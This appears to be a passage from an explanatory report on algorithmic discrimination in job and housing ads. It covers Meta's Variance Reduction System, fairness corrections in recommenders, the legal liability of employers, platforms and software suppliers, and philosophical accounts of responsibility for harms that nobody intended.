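The next remedy came from a lawsuit about housing ads, which Meta settled with the US Justice Department in June 2022. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce disparities in their delivery. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch for housing ads in the US and a plan to extend it to job and credit ads there.

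VRS compares two shares, as Imana and colleagues explain in their 2025 audit of Meta. The expected share is a group's share of all the ad views, for any product, that people in the ad's target audience received over the past 30 days. The actual share is the group's share of views of this particular ad. For sex, the gap is:

variance = ½ × (|women's expected share − women's actual share| + |men's expected share − men's actual share|).

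If women's expected share is 50% and their actual share is 40%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points, meaning 10% of all views would have to move from men to women to match the expected split. Meta calculates a similar figure for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

While the ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and multiplies the bid for each viewer by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views must have a variance by sex of no more than 10 points, and 81% must meet the same limit for estimated race. Meta has no such binding targets for job ads.

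To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads and switched VRS on for one ad in each pair by labelling that ad as housing. In all 18 tests on race, VRS brought the variance below 10 points. The researchers had to estimate the expected shares by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Still, very different ads ended up with much the same racial mix.

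The correction disadvantaged both advertisers and users. With VRS on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair product ad that mainly reached Black women without VRS, the correction reduced the number of people who saw the ad in both of the groups being compared. This is "levelling down", where a gap narrows because one group loses and the other does not gain.

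The correction also seems much weaker for job ads. Labelling the hair ad as a housing ad brought its audience down to 43–44% Black, but labelling it as an employment ad left its audience at least 55% Black. This comparison uses a single ad, but it is the most direct outside evidence of how VRS treats the employment label.

The settlement's terms leave gaps. They count views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every ad equal weight, regardless of size. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the racial target while leaving most views uncorrected, although nothing shows that it has done so. The official reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, would have struggled to find out because it relied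 on data from Meta and its own synthetic dataset.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, July 2025) described VRS as in use for housing ads and, by voluntary extension, for job and credit ads. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether the system has kept running since. Meta announced VRS only for the United States, so employers elsewhere may have had the targeting limits without the correction.

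### A French recommender trained to hide sex

Bied and colleagues also trained a version of their French job recommender in which a second model tried to guess each job seeker's sex from the recommender's internal description of the person and the vacancy. The training penalised the recommender when the guesses were good:

quantity to minimise = error in predicting hires − λ × error in guessing sex.

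A larger λ puts more weight on hiding people's sex. The researchers tried several values on past data, and the table shows the lightest and heaviest penalties. The gaps are averages for people who had found jobs, excluding those whose profiles almost entirely gave away their sex.

| Result | Original | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women whose eventual job was in their top 20 | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
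| Men whose eventual job was in their top 20 | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Recommended pay, women compared with men | 1.2% lower | 0.1% lower | 0.1% lower |
| Recommended weekly hours, women compared with men | 1.9 fewer | 0.35 fewer | 0.31 fewer |
| Jobs in male-dominated occupations, women compared with men | 23.6 points lower | 4.5 points lower | 4.7 points lower |
| Accuracy of the second model's guesses | Not reported | 85% | 53% |

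The heaviest penalty nearly removed the pay gap, but it made the system worse at recommending the jobs people eventually got. The share of women whose eventual job was in their top 20 recommendations fell by 1.8 percentage points, and the share of men fell by 1.3. That is about 400 fewer women and 250 fewer men among the 41,787 people in the test. Bied and colleagues describe this as a reduction in access to employment that affects women more.

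Most of that loss of accuracy was avoidable. The lightest penalty narrowed the gaps almost as much, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points for women and 0.3 for men. With that penalty, the second model could still predict users' sex correctly 85% of the time, so removing almost all information about sex from the recommender reduced accuracy without making the recommendations noticeably more equal.

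The measured loss may also overstate the harm. Bied and colleagues counted a recommendation as successful only if it matched a job the person had got under the old conditions. If the new version suggested a better job that a woman would have applied for and got, their test counted it as a miss. The public employment service never used this version, so nobody knows how job seekers would have responded.

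### Changing what the system aims for

Another approach is to learn from more deliberate choices. Bied and colleagues trained their recommender on hires because a hire shows strong interest on both sides. But hires are scarce. The data covered 1.2 million job seekers and only about 286,000 hires. Applications were more plentiful, with about 14 per person in a group of 12,515 people who had found jobs.

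A job board that learned from hires instead of applications would therefore discard most of its evidence, and its recommendations would probably worsen most in occupations with few past hires. It would also learn more from employers' decisions, including the prejudices behind them. Asking users directly avoids some of this and may also increase engagement, as it did when Meta used surveys to rank videos.

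When a site tests options it would not normally show, the number of clicks it loses depends on how good those options are. Suppose again that recruiters click on 5.25% of men's profiles and 5% of women's. A site that showed only men would get 525 clicks from 10,000 views. Reserving 1,000 of those views for women would reduce the total to 522.5, a loss of less than half a percent. If recruiters clicked on only 1% of the profiles shown in the reserved views, the loss would be about 8%.

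The platform and the recruiters who have to look through less suitable profiles share that loss. When a job board tests vacancies in the same way, job seekers spend time on jobs that may not suit them. Such testing benefits people whom the system had wrongly written off. Evidence that it narrows the gap between men and women on a live job board is still lacking.

A platform could also offer employers equal reach, as Lambrecht and Tucker proposed. Imana and colleagues tried a simple version, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with VRS. But the researchers didn't compare the four campaigns with an ordinary campaign, so the result doesn't show that equal reach costs advertisers nothing extra.

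Splitting an ad budget equally between men and women doesn't guarantee equal views. Corpus and Koenecke found that views by women cost about 10% more on Google. If those prices held, moving enough of the budget to women to equalise the views would reduce total views by only about 0.2%. Men would see the ad about 5% less often and women about 5% more. With a larger price difference, the advertiser would lose more views unless the platform offered a discount.

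Meta's targeting limits prevent employers from arranging this themselves, but Meta could do it for them, since it already estimates the make-up of each audience for its Variance Reduction System (VRS).

### Does a correction need data on sex or race?

The remedies use data on sex or race at different stages. LinkedIn's program uses each candidate's inferred gender when it orders a list. The French recommender needs data on people's sex during training but not when it recommends jobs. Meta uses sex and estimated race to measure the overall gap, but the model that adjusts the bids doesn't receive either for individual viewers. Learning from hires or testing new options doesn't require such data, but checking whether either method has made chances more equal does.

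People who want to avoid using demographic data object to treating individuals differently because of their group, even to correct a disadvantage. LinkedIn has moved some way towards this position. Behzad and colleagues report that the company now also looks for corrections that don't rely on demographic data, and that it says it uses such data cautiously where justified.

The argument for using gender data is that leaving it out did not prevent gendered results at LinkedIn or in the French recommender. Meta's design suggests that using the data and leaving it out may be less different than they seem. The bidding model doesn't receive viewers' gender, but it does receive a numerical summary of each viewer. To move views towards women, it has to rely on something in that summary that tends to differ between women and men, which in effect serves as a proxy for recorded gender.

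A more practical objection is that the data is poor. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race or ethnicity. When Behzad and colleagues used software to infer race from names, its labels matched those of human annotators only 65.5% of the time with four groups and 72% with two. Labels like these can reveal a large average gap, but a program that used them to reorder candidates would often move the wrong people. Users also lose privacy when a company infers traits they chose not to disclose.

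### Is an equal share of views the right target?

LinkedIn and Meta aim for different kinds of equality. LinkedIn tries to match the mix of people who meet the search criteria, so if 48,000 women and 32,000 men qualify, women should get 60% of the places. Meta bases its target on everyone in the ad's audience, whether or not they could do the job, and gives more weight to people who see more ads.

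LinkedIn's target seems better suited to hiring, but it can inherit bias from the way people describe themselves. Suppose 500 men and 500 women can do a job, but only 400 of the women list the required skill, while all the men do. The program will then count the qualified pool as 44% female and treat that share as fair. This could well happen on LinkedIn, where men list more skills than women do in which they have little proficiency.

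Women's share of the results can also stay steady while individual women move in and out of them. When Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over five days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or the top 50. If other women replaced them, the share would stay the same, but recruiters would have less time to notice each woman. The researchers could not tell whether the women who dropped out had found jobs or the ranking had changed.

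Differences in interest make any fixed share harder to defend. Bied and colleagues warn that people may ignore recommendations that stray too far from what they are looking for, which would make the service worse without reducing inequality. But if a platform uses past behaviour to decide who is interested, it is again using the method that produced the skew.

Ebadolahi suggests asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's predictions. Imana and colleagues propose letting people switch off those predictions for job, housing and credit ads. If she knew the setting existed, either option would let a woman who wants to work at a lumber yard correct the platform's guess about her, without anyone deciding what share of lumber ads women in general should see.

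## Who the law holds responsible

The employer, the platform that shows the advert and the supplier whose software sorts the applicants can all influence who gets considered for a job. Lack of intent alone does not protect any of them from a claim of indirect discrimination in Europe or disparate impact in the United States. The outcome often depends on who has to prove what, because the company that runs the system usually holds the records that would show whether the system discriminates.

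### How the burden of proof moves

A European claimant doesn't have to prove the whole case at the outset. American law asks for more at the first step.

| Step | European Union, indirect discrimination | United States, disparate impact at work |
|---|---|---|
| First | The claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination | The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disproportionate effect |
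| Second | The defendant disproves discrimination or justifies the practice | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and a business necessity |
| Third | No separate step, but a milder alternative counts against the justification | The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |

The European rule can help people who face a system they can't inspect. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pay supplements at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, where employees could not tell how the company set them. It held that if a pay system is completely opaque, and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must show that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012) the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose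 anything can count towards a presumption of discrimination. Neither case concerned software that learns, but a ranking model raises the same difficulty. The Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination* (2025) describes how opaque systems make it hard to tell when and how discrimination occurs.

An American claimant usually has to identify the practice that caused the gap between groups, which is difficult when a model combines many features into one score. Since 1991, Congress has allowed courts to treat a whole decision process as a single practice if the claimant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

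Suppose an employer's software passes 12% of male applicants and 8% of female applicants to a recruiter. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decided to repeal guidelines under which a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The repeal does not abolish adverse impact claims, which rest on a statute.

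Few people who face discrimination bring a claim. In France, only 4% of people who said they had faced discrimination while looking for work had contacted an association, a lawyer or the national rights and equality authority, filed a complaint or gone to court, according to the authority's annual report (Défenseur des droits, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, 2026). Someone who never saw a job advert has even less reason to complain, which helps explain why campaign groups brought the main European cases about job ads.

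### The employer

An employer that tells a platform to hide a job from women has made the choice itself, so the claim is one of direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in American law. The best evidence is the employer's own targeting settings. In 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken federal law by excluding women or older people from the audience for job ads on Facebook. The defences are narrow. One is to show that the job genuinely requires someone of one sex.

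If the employer asked the platform to reach everyone, a claimant would have to challenge one of the employer's own neutral practices, such as recruiting through a single social network, and show that it put women at a disadvantage. The employer could reply that the network fills jobs quickly and cheaply, but that defence would be weaker if a second advert elsewhere would have cost little and reached the women the network missed.

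The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, warns that employers who recruit through social media or online recruitment platforms risk breaking equality law. A survey for the Institute found that 96% of Dutch employers distribute vacancies through these channels and 71% use them to search actively for candidates. The Institute advises employers to advertise through several channels, because a platform may exclude people unintentionally, and to ask software suppliers how their systems handle criteria linked to protected characteristics. For example, years of experience are linked to age, and gaps in a CV are more common among women.

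In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped pursuing employers over unintended discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that the Trump administration ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, arguing that they undermine "meritocracy" and treat any imbalance in a workforce as discrimination. The order led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop cases it was pursuing for some workers. Workers can still sue on their own if the agency rejects their complaints, because Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, still covers disparate impact. But they must do so without the help of a public agency that has the power to demand records and the money to analyse them.

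Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination law lets existing employees, but not job applicants, sue over unintended effects. In the regions those courts cover, an older person who never saw a job advert would therefore need evidence of intentional discrimination to sue.

Some states have moved the other way. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, cover software that directs job ads to particular groups or screens applicants. They require employers to keep the related data for four years, so it should still exist if a claimant asks for it. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in recruitment and hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

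### Meta's layoffs and the problem of proof

A suit against Meta, this time as an employer, shows how hard it can be to prove what software did. In May 2026 the company said it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued in federal court in California. According to Ortutay and Olson, the plaintiffs claim that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms.

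The alleged mechanism resembles the one on job boards, because activity is used as a proxy for something the company cares about more. Suppose two employees each produce 100 units of measured activity per month worked, and one of them takes four months' maternity leave. Her total for the year is 800 and her colleague's is 1,200, although they worked at the same pace. Dividing each total by months worked would give both 100. The plaintiffs say Meta did not adjust for leave in this way, and that the method disadvantaged women more because women take more leave for pregnancy and care.

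Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that its decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". If that is true, the suit's theory fails, because no scoring system caused the selection. If managers looked at the scores before choosing, both accounts could be partly right, and the question would be how much weight they gave the scores, which only Meta's internal records could show.

The employees asked the court to stop the layoffs while they pursued their claims, but Judge William Orrick declined. Reuters (2026) quotes him explaining why such claims are hard to prove: "they were not in the rooms where it happened." He was ruling on an emergency request and did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

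The workers had also signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury. Reuters reports that most American workers have signed such agreements, which prevent them from bringing a class action. These limits matter especially for claims about software because a disparate impact shows up in the results for many people. Each worker has to bring a separate case, and confidentiality can stop one from using evidence that another has uncovered.

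### A dating app that reported itself

When an employer has asked for a balanced audience, the platform that chose the viewers is the more obvious defendant. But lawmakers wrote most employment discrimination law with employers in mind. Dutch equality law also covers companies that offer goods or services, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first applied that rule to a matching algorithm in 2023.

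The case concerned Breeze, a dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the app shows each person only a few profiles a day and chooses them by predicting who will match. Its algorithm learned from profile text and users' likes, and had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. Breeze came to suspect that it was showing dark-skinned users less often, partly because some users had complained about a lack of diversity. It asked the Institute what the law allowed it to do.

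The Institute reasoned that when a service works much worse for one group, that group has less access to it. Breeze's practice was neutral on its face but disadvantaged dark-skinned users, so it was indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification, so it had to correct the effect. The Institute added that the correction would not count as positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. This reasoning is useful to any platform that worries about being sued for correcting a similar disadvantage.

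The decision is weak evidence of how such algorithms behave. The Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without citing supporting research, and nobody argued the other side because the company wanted permission to change its system. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, however, cite studies of online dating that make the suspicion plausible.

The legal reasoning should apply at least as strongly to jobs. Breeze had to stop its algorithm from turning users' ethnic preferences into unequal exposure, even though people may lawfully prefer to date someone of their own ethnicity. Recruiters may not lawfully prefer candidates of their own ethnicity, so a job platform that learned from their prejudices would be passing on choices that were often unlawful.

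### The Dutch decision against Meta

Meta, unlike Breeze, contested the case against it. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Institute in 2023 about Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that the company had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. The groups had also complained about age discrimination, but the finding concerned gender.

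According to the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute classed showing job ads as a service under Dutch equality law, so the law covered Meta even though it was not the employer. The groups also did not need to find a woman who had missed out on a particular job.

Their evidence was Global Witness's test ads. These could not rule out real differences in interest or training, but they were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Meta. Meta was much better placed to provide the missing evidence because it could examine who had been eligible to see each ad, what the model had predicted and which auctions the ad had lost. The Institute decided that Meta had not rebutted the presumption.

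The complainants did not have to prove intent. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that under the same Dutch law, it makes no difference whether discrimination is deliberate or accidental. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it had met this duty. Under that approach, ignorance is a poor defence, because a company that has never compared results for men and women can't show that it monitored for stereotyping.

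Meta could also have tried to justify the practice, for instance by arguing that it aims to show people relevant ads. It would then have had to show that its method was appropriate and necessary. Necessity would be harder to argue because the system Meta built for the United States after the 2022 housing settlement can deliver ads more evenly, though at some cost to advertisers.

It is less clear whether "indirect" was the right label. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm. In the Breeze case, the Institute had ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. By contrast, in a case the Council of Europe describes, a Finnish tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds after a lender scored a customer by gender,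 language, age and place of residence. If Facebook's model likewise gives weight to a user's recorded gender, its discrimination is arguably direct too. That would matter to Meta because the law allows only limited exceptions for direct discrimination, while a company can defend an indirect effect by showing a good enough reason for it.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Institute's decisions are advisory, even though they resemble judgments. To force Meta to change, someone would have to go to court, where the decision could serve as evidence but would not bind the judge. Reports of the decision made it sound like a court order. For example, Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, writes that Facebook "must revise" its algorithm.

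### The French decision and Meta's refusal

The Global Witness tests led to four complaints by Dutch and French groups, CNN reported. In France, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, worked with Global Witness to bring a complaint to the Défenseur des droits. The Défenseur issued decision 2025-182 on 10 October 2025.

The authority's annual report summarises the decision without naming the platform. An advert for a childcare job had reached an audience that was 94% female, and an advert for a pilot had reached one that was 85% male. The authority concluded that these results, considered alongside research on how algorithms can automate discrimination, supported a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex. It identified a harm to both men and women, who were each less likely to see jobs in fields where most workers are of the other sex, and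 an additional loss to women if the jobs in male-dominated fields pay better.

Statistical evidence about groups can establish indirect discrimination without any evidence of what a programmer or manager wanted, because indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effects. However, HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the decision as finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination.

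The Défenseur des droits recommended that the platform do whatever was needed to make its job advertising non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

Meta was free to disagree, because the authority's decisions don't bind anyone. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authority can formally instruct it to act by a deadline, and if that fails, it can publish a special report naming the company in France's official gazette. It can also submit its analysis to a court that is hearing a related case. The three months ended in January 2026. In its account of the case that April, the Défenseur des droits described the recommendation but did not report any change by the platform or any further step of its own.

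Eight months before this decision, the Dutch Institute had already found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender, although the complainants called this apparently the first such finding by a European regulator. The decisions show that two national authorities considered outside tests sufficient to make a platform explain itself. Because they relied on much the same evidence, they do not independently confirm that the algorithm is biased.

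An authority can also have a system's algorithms examined directly. In another 2025 case, the Défenseur des droits asked a research team to analyse the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. The researchers found an opaque scoring system that could deduct workers' points and so reduce their income. The authority concluded that this system risked discriminating indirectly against people in a vulnerable economic position. A similar analysis of Facebook's ad delivery would be far stronger evidence than test ads.

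### American platforms and Section 230

Title VII applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, and it defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly procures workers for employers or job opportunities for workers. A claimant suing a platform under Title VII therefore has to show that the platform fits one of these categories or acted as an employer's agent. Real Women in Trucking filed a charge against Meta in December 2022, asking the EEOC to use its investigative powers. The federal retreat therefore weakens that charge more than it weakens a private lawsuit.

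Platforms have another defence that employers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment, for example, the victim generally can't sue the site for carrying it. The dispute is over whether this protection covers a platform's choice of who sees an advert.

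Meta argues that employers write the ads and that deciding where to display other people's material is part of publishing. Some courts have accepted this reasoning for recommendations in general. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer, because the claims could not be separated from Facebook's role as a publisher.

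A typical job ad contains nothing unlawful, so a claim that a platform showed it unevenly to men and women concerns the platform's conduct rather than the employer's wording. A California appeals court took a similar view in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), where a 48-year-old woman alleged that the company had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court allowed her claim to proceed because Facebook's tools had contributed to the alleged illegality. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further and treated an algorithm's recommendations as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

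The argument against protection seems stronger for job ads than for ordinary posts. In the radicalisation case, the harm came from what the posts said, whereas a woman who never sees an ad for a driving job isn't harmed by its content. But *Liapes* involved a platform that let advertisers select people by age and sex, which Meta no longer allows for job ads. A case about ad delivery alone would be a clearer test of the argument.

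*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* is close to such a case. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued in the District of Columbia's Superior Court in February 2025. It alleges that Meta's system steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public university ads to white users, the same pattern that Imana and colleagues measured. The suit relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws. The human rights law covers practices with a discriminatory effect, so the claim doesn't depend on how federal agencies interpret disparate impact. The suit concerns education, but a ruling on Section 230 would also bear on job ads, because the same system delivers both.

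### The software supplier

Suppliers rarely deal with applicants, and they usually argue in their defence that the employer makes the decision. *Mobley v. Workday* tests that defence. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests no person had read the application.

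In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers. But she held that it could be the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had handed its software their traditional task of rejecting candidates. On this reasoning, a supplier could be liable if its software decides which applicants go no further, rather than serving only as a tool for storing applications.

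In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened since September 2020. Workday had said that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. The order settled who could be invited to join the case, but not whether the software treats older people worse. Workday denies that it does and says its customers control their hiring.

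An advantage of suing a supplier is that its records cover thousands of employers, whereas one employer may reject too few people for a pattern to be visible. But each employer can configure the software differently, so Workday can argue that there was no single practice to test. The applicants then have to show that some common component produced the gap.

### The EU's AI Act

European equality law has no clear equivalent of the agent theory for suppliers, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates them directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", to filter applications and to evaluate candidates. LinkedIn's ranking of candidates for recruiters fits that description well. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles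 people, as a model does when it predicts behaviour from someone's history.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has the heaviest duties. It has to manage risks, examine its training data for likely bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it logs its operation automatically and people can oversee it. It may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. An employer that uses the system has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

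It is less certain that the Act covers Facebook's ad delivery. The same system also delivers ads for shoes and holidays, so Meta could argue that it did not intend the system for recruitment. But Meta makes employers label their job ads and applies special rules to them, which would make that argument awkward, and the Act explicitly mentions targeted job advertisements.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

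The Act does not give a rejected applicant a claim for compensation. It would help her mainly as a source of evidence, since logs and bias tests could support a case under equality law, but these may be hard to obtain. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, if they refused, presume a link between a breach and the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claimants therefore still depend on national disclosure rules and on the presumption that worked against Meta in the Netherlands and France.

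## Who is to blame when nobody intended the harm

A court can hold a company liable for indirect discrimination without deciding that anyone there behaved badly. Moral blame is harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person helped cause the outcome, could have known what might happen, and was free to act differently. When a job ad reaches too few women, it may be hard to find anyone who meets all three.

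In an invented case, an employer spends $100 advertising for a logistics manager on a social network, and asks to reach men and women alike. Half of the qualified people in the audience are women, but 6,000 of the 10,000 people who see the ad are men. A shop that sells picture frames has outbid the employer for many of the women. In the past, male users also clicked on similar ads more often than female users did. Engineers trained a model on those clicks, and the company that owns the platform uses it to choose who sees each ad. Neither the employer, the shop, the users, the engineers nor the company wanted women to miss out on the job.

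### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. People usually blame whoever is in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that we should judge each official by what that person caused and chose.

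His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), examines a common excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The shop in our case could say this truthfully. The job advertiser bids the equivalent of $12 per thousand views to appear on one woman's screen, while three shops bid $15, $18 and $20. If the highest bidder drops out, the job ad still loses. But the other two shops could say the same, and if we accepted the excuse from all three, no shop would have made the job ad lose.

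Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. By that standard, all three shops helped keep the ad off the woman's screen, because any one of them could have outbid it alone. That doesn't make them blameworthy. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that blame requires a fault as well as a cause, and bidding for customers is not normally a fault.

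Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. An investigator who asks why fewer women saw the ad faces thousands of causes, including every click in the training data. If the investigator asks instead why nobody at the company compared the audiences of its job ads by sex, there are far fewer causes, and the investigator could find out who had the authority to order the comparison.

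In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her argument. Companies spread decisions about software across many people, different teams write different parts, and each program depends on other programs and on hardware. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents. The researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person.

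Nissenbaum also warned that people dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, blame the computer, and let companies own software without accepting liability for it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now build on models that others have trained, which involves even more people. But they consider tracing the resulting harms a technical challenge that engineers can tackle. Calling a skewed job ad a "bug" is also a poor excuse, because the software may be working exactly as its designers planned.

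### When nobody can predict the machine

In the problem Thompson described, too many people contributed to the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible.

Matthias's first premise is that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. His second is that a machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation. For example, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make mistakes. Matthias also thinks that society can't realistically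 give up such machines, so he concludes that it must find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

Much of this fits the logistics ad. Matthias observes that as a programmer's influence over a machine shrinks, the influence of the machine's surroundings grows. A model that learns from clicks gets much of its behaviour from users the engineers will never meet.

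The usual reply is that the maker still controls the decision to release an unpredictable machine. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. A platform that shows job ads does have a choice, because it could stop using predicted clicks to decide who sees them, although competition from other advertisers could still skew the audience.

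A second footnote reveals a more serious problem with applying Matthias's argument here. He accepts that a maker can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this because it doesn't rule out an individual error. That is reasonable for a single error like the one that affected the executive on the 34th floor, but a skewed audience is a statistical pattern. Although nobody at the platform can foresee that one particular woman will miss the logistics ad, someone who counts the viewers of a few thousand similar ads can foresee that most of them will be men. Matthias's gap may therefore exist for an individual missed view, but it is much harder to defend for a repeated pattern.

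### Young on injustice without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought looking for a culprit was often not enough. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she describes structural injustice, which arises when many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules. Together, their actions expose large groups to domination or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others benefit.

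Young's main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner at the bottom of a supply chain like this can say that competition leaves no money for better ventilation, and the shopper at the top has never met the workers. Young would still punish a manager who breaks labour law or has workers beaten. But she argues that punishing him doesn't change the pressures that produce such factories, or excuse everyone else who contributes to them.

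Iris Marion Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under what she calls the liability model, we trace a past harm to particular people who acted knowingly and voluntarily, and treat the harm as a departure from acceptable conditions. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. This responsibility concerns mainly the future, may require people to question conditions they regard as normal, and can be met only by acting with others.

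Shared responsibility need not be equal. *Responsibility for Justice*, a review of Young's last book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that what we can ask of people depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in ending the injustice. In the case of job ads, asking women to support an audit or a joint complaint would be more sensible than telling them to click on more logistics jobs.

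A repeated pattern of skewed ads could be a structural injustice in Young's sense if it cut many women off from a large share of suitable jobs, but a single skewed ad is not. The audits of Facebook are evidence of repeated skew in delivery, but they didn't measure how many women lost work as a result.

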